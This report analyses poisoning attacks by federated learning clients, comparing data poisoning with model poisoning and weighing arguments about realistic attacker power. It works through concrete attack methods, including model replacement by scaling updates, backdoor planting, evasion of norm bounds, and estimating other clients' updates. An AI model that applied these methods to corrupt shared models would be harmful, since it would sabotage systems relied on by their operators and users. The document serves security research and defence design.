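# Data Poisoning and Model Poisoning by Federated Learning Clients: What Each Attacker Can Do

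## How federated training works and where an attacker can interfere

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each participant, called a client, may be a personal device such as a phone or an institution such as a hospital or a bank. A client trains the shared model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to the model to a central server, which combines the changes from many clients. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (Wang, Charles and colleagues, 2021) lists uses including next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, financial fraud detection, and drug discovery by a consortium.

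This arrangement protects privacy, but it also prevents the server from inspecting the training data, so an attacker who gains influence over a client can corrupt the shared model. Such attacks are called poisoning, and they take two forms. In data poisoning, the attacker changes a client's training data, and the client's unmodified code then trains on it. In model poisoning, the attacker controls what the client sends and can submit anything. A client controlled this way is called Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a participant that may behave arbitrarily.

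Model poisoning gives an attacker more options than data poisoning does. Researchers disagree about how much these extra options help, and therefore about which threat a defender should plan for.

### One round of training

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term federated learning and the standard algorithm, federated averaging. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of each round, the server samples some of the available clients. A phone may have to be idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi to count as available. The server sends each selected client a training program and the current global model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters, written here as θ.

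Each client then runs the program on its local data. The program divides the data into batches. For each batch it computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a change to the parameters would raise the model's error fastest, and it moves the local model a small step the opposite way. A number called the learning rate scales the step. After the last batch, the client subtracts the global model it received from the local model it now has. This difference is the update, and the client sends it to the server. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the global model and begins the next round. (In the original version clients sent back their whole local models. Averaging those gives the same result.)

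A client with more data takes more training steps and gets more weight in the server's average. With n examples, a batch size of B and E passes over its data, a client takes E × n / B steps. The server weights each client by its share of all the examples in the round.

Most federated learning takes place in one of two settings, which *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) calls cross-device and cross-silo. They offer an attacker different opportunities. Cross-device training draws on up to ten billion phones or other personal devices, of which the server typically selects between 50 and 5,000 in a round. Cross-silo training joins between two and a hundred institutions, most of which take part in every round. If a server samples 1,000 devices in each of 1,000 rounds from a population of ten million, a given device takes part 0.1 times on average.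 An attacker with one phone will therefore probably never take part, whereas an attacker inside one of ten hospitals takes part in every round.

### The points of interference

An attacker on a client can alter the stored data, the training code, or the message that carries the update to the server. *Threats to Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and Yang, 2020) places data poisoning during local data collection and model poisoning during local training. In label flipping, a simple form of data poisoning, the attacker might relabel every handwritten 1 on the client as a 7 and then run the unmodified training code.

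Controlling a client's training code gives an attacker the same power as controlling the message it sends, because altered code can output any vector that an altered message could contain. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists the learning rate, the number of passes and the batch size among the things a malicious participant may control. Just multiplying the learning rate of a single training step by 100 makes the resulting update 100 times as long, without changing any data. The survey also covers attackers who run the server or eavesdrop on the network, but they fall outside this comparison of data and model poisoning by clients.

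The definitions of the two capabilities do not depend on how hard it is in practice to take over a client's training code.

### The two capabilities as sets

Let A stand for the honest training procedure. Given a dataset D and the global model θ, it returns a local model A(D, θ). Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, accordingly write the update of a data poisoner as

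A(D, θ) − θ.

An update is reachable if this expression produces it for some permitted dataset D. An attacker who can only poison data is limited to sending reachable updates, while one who can poison the model can send any vector with the right number of entries.

Papers differ on what data the attacker is permitted to use. Lyu and colleagues distinguish dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker may attach any label to an example, from clean-label attacks, in which some process certifies the labels and the attacker can alter only the examples. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) separates clients whose entire dataset the attacker can corrupt from clients where the attacker can corrupt only a fraction of it. For images, *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier,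 2024) requires whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255 and a label from the existing list. The paper depicts the result as nested regions, in which the gradients of valid images lie inside the gradients of arbitrary numerical inputs, which lie inside the space of all vectors. Each restriction on the data shrinks the innermost region.

An attacker who controls the update a client sends can always run the honest code on poisoned data and send the result, so model poisoning can produce any update that data poisoning can. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) accordingly treats model poisoning as subsuming dirty-label data poisoning. Avent and colleagues conclude that a defence that works against every possible update also works against poisoned data.

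An attacker who forges updates can send any update that poisoned data could produce, but this does not establish how many other updates forging allows. There are certainly some that poisoned data cannot produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no choice of data can produce a gradient of 5, while a forged update can contain a 5 wherever the attacker likes. But sending such an update helps the attacker only if no update produced by poisoned data would do comparable damage. In 2019, Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger, though they knew of no formal result showing this. They expected the size of the gap to depend on the type of model and the number of corrupted clients.

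### Three differences that comparisons tend to bundle

Experiments that compare data poisoning with model poisoning often change more than which updates the attacker can send. They may also change whether the attacker can revise the attack between rounds and whether the attacker sees the current global model.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also distinguish attackers by when they act and what they can see. An offline attacker poisons the client once, before training starts, while an online attacker adapts as training goes on. A white-box attacker can read the current global model, while a no-box attacker sees neither its parameters nor its outputs. Combining these options with the two forms of poisoning gives eight possible attackers, but Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only two realistic: a no-box, offline data poisoner and a white-box, online model poisoner. They reason that anyone who has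 broken into a device far enough to read the model could also forge updates, and that anyone who cannot read the model has nothing to adapt to. This may well be a fair description of real attackers, but any measured gap between the two combines the effects of the form of poisoning, timing and access to the model. It therefore cannot show how much of the gap arises because a data poisoner can send only updates that training on some data would produce.

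*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) defines a static data poisoner, who fixes the data before training, and an adaptive one, who reads each new global model and chooses fresh data in response. Both run the honest training routine unchanged. A third attacker replaces the routine, which this report calls model poisoning. The adaptive data poisoner differs from the static one only in what the attacker knows and when the attacker can act, and the model poisoner differs from the adaptive data poisoner only in the set of possible updates. The paper reserves the word "Byzantine" for a still stronger attacker who also cheats in the cryptographic protocol that adds up the updates.

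Bouaziz and colleagues made the second of these comparisons in their experiments. Both of their attackers see the model's parameters and recompute the attack at every training step, so they differ only in that the data poisoner is limited to gradients that data can produce, while the other attacker can send any gradient. This setup gives the data poisoner far more access than data poisoners usually have.

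A fixed poisoned dataset D can produce a different update each round, because the honest code recomputes the update A(D, θ) against each new global model θ. Even an offline data poisoner's attack therefore adapts somewhat as training proceeds. Being able to revise an attack helps little if the server selects the client only once. Avent and colleagues also describe an intermediate state of knowledge, the "stale whitebox", in which the attacker has to work from the copy of the model it saw when a client it controlled last took part.

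### A worked example

Logistic regression is simple enough that we can calculate the size of the gap. The model is a weight vector w. Each example is a feature vector x with a label y of +1 or −1, and the model predicts the label from the sign of the weighted sum of the features. Suppose the client's code guarantees that no feature vector is longer than 1.

The gradient for one example is the feature vector or its negative, times a multiplier between 0 and 1. The formulas in *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* (2025) give the multiplier as 1 − exp(−loss), where the loss measures how wrong the model is on that example. The multiplier is close to 0 when the model is confidently right, one half when it is undecided, and close to 1 when it is confidently wrong. Neither this gradient nor the average over a batch can therefore be longer than 1, whatever features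 and labels the attacker picks.

A client that trains for one pass over 100 examples in batches of ten takes ten steps. With a learning rate of 0.1 and gradients of length at most 1, each step moves the local model by at most 0.1, so all ten move it by at most 1. If the server averages updates from 100 equally weighted clients, this client can shift the global model by at most 0.01 per round. A forged update has no such limit, so an attacker who wants to move the global model by 50 can send an update of length 5,000.

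The data poisoner's limit depends on the restriction on features and on the model. If the code accepted feature vectors of length 1,000, the gradients could be almost that long too. For models with more than two classes, *Beyond Uniform Lipschitz Condition in Differentially Private Optimization* (2022) gives a bound of √2 times the length of the feature vector, measured after appending a constant 1 to it, as the standard formulation does. Features of length 1 then allow gradients of length up to 2, which doubles every limit above.

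Plain averaging, which gives each update its weight and adds up the results, is what leaves the forged update unlimited. The formula by which a server combines updates is its aggregation rule, and several alternatives exist:

- Norm bounding scales down any update longer than a fixed threshold to that threshold, then averages.
- Trimmed mean handles each parameter separately, discards a set number of the largest and smallest values, and averages the rest.
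- Multi-Krum scores each update by its distance from its nearest neighbours and averages only the updates with the lowest scores.

Researchers group trimmed mean and Multi-Krum under robust aggregation, since both discard outlying values or updates.

Suppose the server in the example adopts norm bounding with a threshold of 1, which limits both attackers' updates to that length. The data poisoner's update was never longer than 1, so it stays the same. The server scales the forged update down from 5,000 to 1, which reduces its effect on the global model to 0.01.

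More local data raises the data poisoner's limit again, at least under plain averaging. A client with 1,000 examples instead of 100 takes 100 steps and can move its local model by up to 10.

| Attack on one of 100 equally weighted clients | Longest possible update | Largest shift, plain averaging | Largest shift, norm bounding at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning, 100 examples | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
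| Data poisoning, 1,000 examples | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Model poisoning | No limit | No limit | 0.01 |

The original version of federated averaging would add to this because it weights clients by how much data they have. If the other 99 clients hold 100 examples each, the poisoner's 1,000 examples get about 9 per cent of the total weight, and the largest shift under plain averaging rises from 0.1 to about 0.92. Norm bounding alone does not remove this advantage, since it limits an update's length but not its weight. Shejwalkar and colleagues based their data poisoning attacks on the longer update that more data produces. On a set of handwritten characters, they found that flipping the labels of more data steadily lengthened the update. They also argue that a phone can process only so much data in one round, and they put the plausible maximum at 100 times the average honest client's dataset.

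### Direction and the attacker's goal

Once norm bounding has made the updates equal in length, they differ only in direction. A model poisoner can forge an update of length 1 in any direction. In logistic regression, a data poisoner can also push in any direction by storing examples that point that way, but the multiplier makes some pushes much weaker than others.

When the global model's weight vector has length 5, the distance that the client covers in its ten steps depends on the example it trains on. If the poisoner stores copies of one example that points along the weights but carries the wrong label, the model confidently predicts the other label, so the multiplier stays near 1 and the steps cover about 0.99. If the example is at right angles to the weights, the model initially gives both labels equal probability, and the steps cover about 0.45. Pushing the weights further in the direction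 they already point is hardest. Even with a well-chosen example, the steps cover only about 0.06, because the model has almost nothing left to learn in that direction.

Which of these directions an attacker needs depends on the goal. An untargeted attack is meant to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. Even a small drop can be worthwhile, because, as Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, an operator whose model reaches 80 per cent accuracy may never learn that 85 was possible. In the example, the natural way to lower accuracy is to push against the current weights, and the data poisoner can do that at nearly full strength. Under norm bounding, the ability to forge updates would therefore add almost nothing to that attack in this round.

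A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chose, while the model's accuracy on everything else stays normal. Avent and colleagues describe an attacker who adds a small visual mark to pictures of green cars and labels them as birds, so the trained model classifies any marked green car as a bird. Other backdoors need no mark and might, for example, make the model misclassify all green cars.

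In the logistic model, a mark of this kind would be a feature that honest examples never contain. Honest training leaves the weight on that feature at zero, so changing it moves the model at right angles to its existing weights. A data poisoner whose examples contain only the mark can move that weight by about 0.45 in ten steps, while a forged update under the same norm bound can move it by 1. Honest clients don't reverse either change, because their gradients are zero for a feature that their data lacks.

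## The case for assuming that the attacker controls the training code

A phone that takes part in federated learning belongs to its user, who can alter its software or lose control of it to malware. Federated learning enrols thousands or millions of devices without restricting who may join, and some crowd-sourced projects accept anyone who runs the software, modified or not. Operators therefore cannot rule out that an attacker controls some of the devices. For these reasons, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the attacker controls everything on the device, from the data to the final parameters.

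The server has few ways to detect that a client has altered its training code. It never receives the client's data, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that existing frameworks do not verify that a client trained correctly. An unusual update is weak evidence of tampering, because honest clients hold very different data. Learning from that variety is the reason to use federated learning, so a server that rejected every unusual update would lose much of the benefit.

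### How secure aggregation hides a forged update

Some systems also hide the individual updates from the server, because an update can reveal private data. A word-prediction model, for instance, typically has parameters for each word in its vocabulary that change only if the user typed that word, so anyone who reads the update can list the words. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) presents a protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. If two clients hold the values 3 and 5 and share the mask 40, they send 43 and −35. The server can't work out either client's value from these numbers, but it can add them to get 8. Further steps let the server remove leftover masks when up to a third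 of the clients drop out.

The same masks protect an attacker, because the server cannot tell whether a sum contains a forged update, let alone which client sent it. Avent and colleagues list the inability to enforce well-formed inputs among the protocol's limitations, and *CQSA* (2026) still counts the server's inability to see individual updates as an obstacle to detecting Byzantine clients. According to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), the protocol's overhead grows with the square of the number of users, so Google's system runs it on groups of at most a few hundred, which still gives the server a coarse view through one sum per group.

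It is less clear how many deployments work this way. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, surveyed nine industrial platforms and found secure aggregation in only four. Three of the other five offer homomorphic encryption or multi-party computation, which can also hide updates from the server, so the count may understate how often updates are hidden. When they are not hidden, the server can at least measure each update's length, and a greatly enlarged one would stand out.

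### One client can set the average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single Byzantine client can dictate the result of any weighted average. Suppose the server receives vectors V₁ to Vₙ and computes

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ,

where the weights λ are fixed and none of them is zero. The attacker controls client n, knows the other vectors and wants the result to be some vector U. Setting F equal to U and solving for the attacker's own vector gives

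Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

With equal weights of 1/n, this becomes

Vₙ = nU − (V₁ + … + Vₙ₋₁).

To make the average of n updates equal a chosen target, the attacker sends n times the target minus the sum of the other clients' updates. Multiplying by n offsets the division by n, and the subtraction cancels the other updates. For example, suppose there are 100 clients and one parameter, and the other 99 clients each send 0.2. To make the average −1, the attacker sends −100 − 19.8, or −119.8, which brings the total to −100.

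The proof covers both equal weighting and weighting by dataset size. It also covers secure aggregation, since a sum is a weighted average with different weights, although the total must stay within the fixed range of the protocol's arithmetic. The server could defeat the attack by giving the attacker a weight of zero, but it would have to know which client was the attacker. A data poisoner usually cannot produce the required vector. In the earlier logistic regression example, poisoning 100 examples could shift the average by at most 0.01.

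Blanchard and colleagues assume that the attacker knows every other client's vector. Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, call this unrealistic in a typical federated system, but note that an attacker can estimate the sum of the other updates. Because updates change little between rounds near convergence, a client that took part in the last round can subtract its own contribution from the change in the global model and use the remainder as its estimate.

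A poor estimate costs the attacker surprisingly little. If the other updates really sum to S and the attacker guesses Ŝ, the average comes out as

U + (S − Ŝ) / n.

An attacker who knows nothing about the others' updates and guesses zero gets U plus S/n, where S/n is what the honest clients would have contributed anyway. The attacker therefore does not need to know the others' updates in any round where that contribution is small.

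### Replacing the whole model

Bagdasaryan and colleagues use this to substitute a complete model of the attacker's choosing, an attack they call model replacement. Write θ for the current global model, X for the attacker's model, u₁ to uₙ for the updates, and η for the server's learning rate, which scales the average before the server adds it. The next global model is

θ + (η/n)(u₁ + … + uₙ).

Setting this equal to X and solving for the attacker's update gives

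uₙ = (n/η)(X − θ) − (u₁ + … + uₙ₋₁).

As the global model converges, the honest updates increasingly pull in different directions and their sum approaches zero. Dropping that sum leaves

uₙ ≈ (n/η)(X − θ).

The attacker trains X, subtracts the global model and multiplies the difference by n/η.

With 100 equally weighted clients, all taking part, and a server learning rate of 1, the factor is 100. If X is 0.5 away from the global model, the attacker sends an update of length 50, and averaging shrinks it back to 0.5. Suppose each of the 99 honest updates has length 1. If their directions are unrelated, their sum has length of only about 10, and they push the result about 0.1 away from X. Early in training, when honest clients largely agree, their sum could approach 99 and move the model by almost 1, twice as far as the attacker's update does. The attack therefore depends on convergence, and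 *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* describes it as ineffective before then. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reply that deployed models keep training after they converge, so attackers keep getting opportunities.

To obtain X, the attacker starts from the global model and trains it on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples, so that it stays accurate on other inputs. A low learning rate keeps X close to θ. An attacker who does not know n or η can raise the scaling factor a little each round and test whether the backdoor has appeared in the new global model. Even a factor too small to replace the global model fully can plant a usable backdoor.

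When the server weights clients by how many examples they hold, *Attack of the Tails* (2020) gives the factor as the number of examples held by all clients in the round divided by the number the attacker holds. If 99 clients have 100 examples each and the attacker has 1,000, a factor of 10.9 is enough. In the scheme that Bonawitz and colleagues describe, clients report their own example counts, so an attacker who controls the code could also overstate its count.

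Norm bounding removes most of this power. With a threshold of 1, the server scales the update of length 50 down to 1, and the global model moves 0.01 towards X instead of 0.5. The attacker would need 50 such rounds to move the model by 0.5, even if the honest clients never pulled it back. An institution that takes part in every round might manage that, but a phone that the server selects once cannot.

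Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested an attacker who knows the threshold on update length. If the threshold is M and the attacker multiplies its update by β, it trains a model within M/β of the global one, so that the scaled update stays within the threshold. The experiment used handwritten digits, 30 clients per round and one attacker in every round. Thresholds of 3, 5 and 10 limited the attacker's update before scaling to lengths of 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33. A threshold of 3 stopped the backdoor and barely affected the main task. In most rounds, about 90 per cent of honest updates were shorter than 2. A threshold of 5 did not stop the backdoor alone, but adding a little random noise to the aggregate helped. Sun and colleagues caution that an attacker might do better by searching directly for the most damaging update within the threshold.

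Secure aggregation hides each client's update, so the server can't measure the update's length and shorten it if necessary. Sun and colleagues suggest range proofs, which let a client prove cryptographically that a hidden value lies within permitted limits. In 2019, researchers were still looking for versions efficient enough to use. Without such proofs, a system with secure aggregation leaves the attacker with nearly all the power that Blanchard's result describes.

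### What a worst-case guarantee covers

Blanchard and colleagues also defined a standard for aggregation rules. Even if up to f of the n vectors are arbitrary and depend on the honest ones, the rule must return a vector that points, on average, in broadly the same direction as the true gradient, and whose size stays under control. They proved that Krum, a version of Multi-Krum that keeps only the vector with the lowest score, meets this standard if 2f + 2 is less than n and the honest gradients are not too noisy. With 100 clients, Krum can tolerate up to 48 attackers.

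The definition of Byzantine behaviour places no condition on the bad vectors, so one proof that they cannot steer training off course covers label flipping, backdoor triggers and future attacks. The proof also covers accidents such as stalled processes and skewed data samples, which Blanchard and colleagues mention as ordinary causes of Byzantine behaviour.

The proof does assume that the honest clients all draw their data independently from the same distribution, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that this is plainly false in federated learning. A backdoor attacker may also succeed without disrupting training. A worst-case guarantee therefore covers data poisoning only as far as its other assumptions hold.

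### Why researchers keep choosing this attacker

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* studies model poisoning because this attack exploits the server's inability to see clients' data or training. The attacker controls only one client, usually one of ten in a round, and cannot see the other clients' current updates. The paper aims to show that control over the update is dangerous even when the attacker has few other advantages.

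In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) attacked the learning process because existing data poisoning attacks had achieved little against robust aggregation. In each round, their attacker works out which way the global model would move without interference and crafts updates that push it as far as possible the opposite way. They imagine a company sabotaging a competitor's system with fake or compromised devices that make up less than half of the total. One version of the attacker knows every honest client's data and local model. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers rarely have this knowledge in practice and use this version to estimate an upper bound on the threat.

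Recent work has dropped some of these assumptions but still assumes that the attacker controls the updates. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) argues that coordinating thousands of hijacked phones is too costly and too easy to detect, so each of its compromised clients works alone, without knowing the server's defence. The paper describes malware that spreads through malicious apps, unpatched vulnerabilities or corrupted software updates, detects that a phone takes part in federated learning, and alters the model update before the phone sends it. *XFED* cites the Android malware families Triada and Joker as precedents for stealthy interference on devices. These show that attackers can take over phones, but the federated learning part of the scenario remains hypothetical.

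Convention is another reason to assume that the attacker controls the training code. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes coordinated clients that send arbitrary updates as the standard setting for testing robust aggregation, and tests its own defence with 9 malicious clients out of 25. *FLAegis* (2025) tests both data and model poisoning, and its model poisoners coordinate to do as much damage as possible. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) studies malicious clients that manipulate gradients strategically. Using a shared setting makes defences comparable, but its popularity isn't evidence that such attackers exist.

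### The objection that a worst case may describe nobody

Chen and colleagues argue that much of the literature overstates the danger by assuming attackers have powers they would not have. Some attacks require a malicious client to take part in several chosen rounds in a row. If the server selects a tenth of the clients at random each time, a given client has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being in five particular rounds. Other attacks need at least four malicious clients among the ten selected from 100. To be 99 per cent sure of that, an attacker would have to control about 70 of the 100. When Chen and colleagues reran well-known attacks under more practical conditions, several stopped working or visibly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

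Most of these criticisms are about how often the attacker takes part, and they also apply to data poisoners. Planning for arbitrary updates also has drawbacks. Avent and colleagues suggest that the Byzantine model may be too strong when the real threat is poisoned data, and that a rule designed for that narrower threat might work better. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that median-based rules greatly reduce the accuracy of complex models when clients' data differ.

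Defenders of the worst-case assumption reply that a security margin should not rest on a guess about who will attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues compare a backdoor to other software vulnerabilities, which are dangerous even if exploiting them works only some of the time. They also follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works.

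Rare participation gives limited protection against model replacement, because under plain averaging one well-timed selection can be enough. In the earlier cross-device example, where each phone takes part 0.1 times on average, an attacker with 50 phones can expect five selections and has a better than 99 per cent chance of at least one.

This reply justifies testing defences against arbitrary updates, but the success rate of a worst-case attack is still not an estimate of real risk. The reply is most persuasive when a defence barely affects accuracy, as with norm bounding in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. If a defence noticeably lowers accuracy for honest users, an operator has to consider how likely the attack is.

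## The case that most realistic attackers control only data

In a 2022 paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Shejwalkar and three colleagues, two of them at Google, tried to work out how likely different attacks are in federated learning as companies run it, based on who could carry them out. They argue that an attacker has to break into a device to forge its updates but can poison its data without breaking into anything. They therefore expect an operator to face either a modest number of clients with poisoned data or a tiny number that send forged updates. They considered only untargeted attacks.

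### Eight attackers reduced to two

They consider only two of the eight possible attackers realistic. They reject the other six for the following reasons, where "once" means before training and "revised" means repeatedly during training.

| Attacker | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoning, no-box, once | Rejected | Controlling the code gives access to the model |
| Model poisoning, no-box, revised | Rejected | Controlling the code gives access to the model |
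| Model poisoning, white-box, once | Rejected | Revising the attack would do more damage |
| Model poisoning, white-box, revised | Kept | |
| Data poisoning, no-box, once | Kept | |
| Data poisoning, no-box, revised | Rejected | The attacker has nothing to base revisions on |
| Data poisoning, white-box, once | Rejected | Anyone who can read the model could forge updates |
| Data poisoning, white-box, revised | Rejected | Anyone who can read the model could forge updates |

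The two no-box model poisoners are impossible, because the server sends the global model to the client's training code, and whoever controls that code has the model. A white-box model poisoner could choose to attack only once, but would gain nothing by it.

The no-box data poisoner who revises the attack is harder to dismiss. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that querying the model a phone uses for its predictions would not help this attacker, because that model is a separate copy from the one in training. But in one of their attacks, the data poisoner trains a stand-in model on the compromised clients' data and gives each example the label to which the stand-in assigns the lowest probability. The poisoner does this once, before training, but could retrain the stand-in as new data arrives. The copy on the phone may also be more informative than they allow, because if the operator regularly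 releases newly trained models, that copy is probably an earlier version of the one in training.

They reject the two white-box data poisoners because, in cross-device training, the server sends the current model only to the clients it has selected. To see the model in most rounds, an attacker would have to break into a great many phones. That attacker could then also forge updates from those phones, and so would not be limited to poisoning data.

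### What it costs to forge updates at scale

In earlier studies of untargeted attacks, the attacker typically controlled 20 to 50 per cent of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that 25 per cent of Gboard's clients would be 250 million phones. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and root them (gain full administrative control). The attacker could also rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that has so far escaped detection, or build a new one by compromising a popular app or a software component that many apps share.

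Keeping control of the phones adds to the cost. The attacker has to evade Android's malware scanner and its checks for abuse. A team of skilled engineers may also have to keep the malicious code working as the app changes, and work out what the app is training each time. Shejwalkar and colleagues doubt that anyone would go to this trouble, because a team with such access could instead steal passwords, commit advertising or bank fraud, or demand ransoms. An insider at the app's developer might reach 10 per cent of clients or more, but would probably also control the server and so not need to attack through clients.

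At $25 each, 250 million phones would cost $6.25 billion, not including the cost of rooting them. However, the price limits only the number of phones an attacker can buy, and the share of clients that number represents depends on the size of the system. Mouri and colleagues simulate a cross-device system of 10,000 clients in which the attacker controls between 1 and 30 per cent. Thirty per cent of those clients is 3,000 phones, which would cost $75,000. Assuming that an attacker controls a large share of clients may therefore be reasonable for a small app, even though it is absurd for Gboard. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves count systems with only a few thousand clients as cross-device.

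The comparison with fraud also assumes an attacker who wants quick money. Yet one of the researchers' reasons for studying untargeted attacks is that a company might use them to make a competitor's service slightly worse. Stealing passwords would not achieve that. The researchers suggest that the attacker could instead alter the app on the hijacked phones to imitate the effects of a poisoned model. That would affect only those phones, but a poisoned global model reaches every user.

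### Poisoning data through ordinary use

Poisoning data can be as easy as mislabeling an email. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) imagine hackers who want to disrupt the training of a spam filter in a highly secure email system at a government or university. The hackers have ordinary accounts and mark spam as legitimate. The filter trains on those labels and learns to let similar messages through. A phone company that trains a detector for fraudulent text messages could face the same problem. In the paper's formal definition, poisoned clients follow the training procedure exactly and only their labels are wrong.

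The example is hypothetical, and they cite no real case. It is still plausible, because the attacker uses a feature the designers provided on purpose. In *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, Google's engineers mention a similar threat, "content farms using uncompromised phones to steer a model", but leave it outside the scope of their design. Checking that a phone runs genuine software does not stop these content farms, because their phones do run it.

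The spam example doesn't fit neatly into the scheme of eight attackers. The users keep labelling mail during training and can see which messages the filter catches. They are therefore closer to a data poisoner who revises the attack, a type Shejwalkar and colleagues reject, than to one who acts once and sees nothing.

### Why they expect poisoned data to do less harm

Shejwalkar and colleagues expect each data poisoner to do little damage, partly because a model poisoner can forge updates that no valid data would produce. They illustrate this with the earlier example of max(x, y), whose gradient is always 0 or 1.

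Many neural networks contain functions of this kind, in units that output the larger of zero and a weighted sum of their inputs. But the max function supplies only one of the factors multiplied together to give a weight's gradient. If a weight multiplies an input of 200, and the model's error rises by 0.5 for each increase of 1 in the unit's output, the gradient for that weight is 200 × 1 × 0.5, or 100, when the unit is active, and 0 when it is not.

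If a unit is inactive on every example the attacker is allowed to store, the gradient for the weights that feed it is zero, so no poisoned data can change those weights in that step. A forged update can set them to anything. Shejwalkar and colleagues rely on their accuracy measurements to show that forged updates also do more damage.

### The ceilings of 0.1 and 0.01 per cent

"Back to the Drawing Board" (Shejwalkar et al., 2022) puts the largest realistic share of compromised clients at about 0.1 per cent for data poisoning and 0.01 per cent for model poisoning. For an app with a billion installations, those shares equal a million phones with poisoned data or 100,000 phones that send forged updates.

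These ceilings are the judgement of people who know these systems well, not measurements. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute them to the survey by Avent and colleagues, which Kairouz also co-wrote, and to discussions at a 2020 Google workshop. The survey's discussion of attackers contains no such percentages, only the claim that the number of clients able to poison data "may be much higher" than the number able to forge updates, especially in cross-device training.

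Other researchers have accepted the general argument more readily than the numbers. Shejwalkar's dissertation, *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* (2023), repeats both the argument and the numbers, but an earlier chapter assumes that up to 25 per cent of clients are malicious, because the defences it tests were supposed to withstand that many. *PoiCGAN* (2026), which proposes a data poisoning attack, calls model poisoning far less practical because it costs more and depends on system permissions, but offers no measurements of access. Chen and colleagues also cite the cost of a botnet, yet they treat 1 to 10 per cent as practical, which is at least ten times the higher ceiling. Part of the difference may be that their simulations have 100 clients, so a single attacker is already 1 per cent. Peng and colleagues call a limit of 0.1 per cent restrictive and run experiments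 with 10 per cent.

Of the nine industrial platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed, seven list no security guarantee against poisoning. Most operators therefore seem unworried, but this is weak support for the low ceilings, because they attribute the lack of defences to the defences' complexity, computing demands and need for extra infrastructure.

The ceilings cannot hold in small systems. One hijacked phone among 1,000 clients is 0.1 per cent of the total, which is ten times the ceiling for model poisoning.

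The ratio between the two ceilings may matter more than either number. In the earlier logistic regression example with norm bounding, a data poisoner's update was 99, 45 or 6 per cent as long as a forged one, depending on the direction. If ten clients poison their data for every one that forges updates, their combined update is 9.9, 4.5 or 0.6 times as long as the forger's, and poisoned data would be the greater danger in two of the three directions. If the true ratio were two to one, the forger would be stronger in two of the three. Under plain averaging the ratio hardly matters, because a single forged update can be any length.

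The ceilings are also less reassuring about backdoors. Avent and colleagues note that targeted attacks may need fewer compromised clients than untargeted ones, and breaking into each phone costs the same whatever the attacker's goal.

### Why institutions might be safer

Shejwalkar and colleagues dismiss model poisoning in cross-silo training. They argue that an outsider would have to break into a bank or hospital with professionally maintained software and stay there unnoticed to forge updates round after round. Institutions that colluded would breach their contracts, and one that hacked another would risk prosecution. They do not regard the well-known data breaches as precedents, because those intruders stole information quickly and did not alter the infrastructure. They call a takeover "practically unlikely". In an undated set of slides, *On the True Risks of Poisoning Attacks on Federated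 Learning*, Houmansadr goes further and says it is impossible to break in without detection.

The remaining threat comes from customers or patients who supply false records. An institution can inspect those records and remove mislabelled ones, which the operator of a phone app cannot do.

This argument is much stronger for outsiders than for the participating institutions. A bank that wants to forge its own updates already runs the training code, so it doesn't need to break in, and under plain averaging it needs no accomplice. Only the contract and the risk of getting caught deter it. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves describe federated learning as a way for "mutually untrusted" clients to collaborate, with competing banks as an example.

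An intruder may not need to stay long, either. The paper's own model poisoning attack multiplies an update by as much as 10²⁰, and one such update is enough to ruin the global model if the server uses plain averaging. The operator would probably notice and restore an earlier copy, so staying longer matters mainly for attacks meant to remain hidden.

### The data poisoner who can read the model

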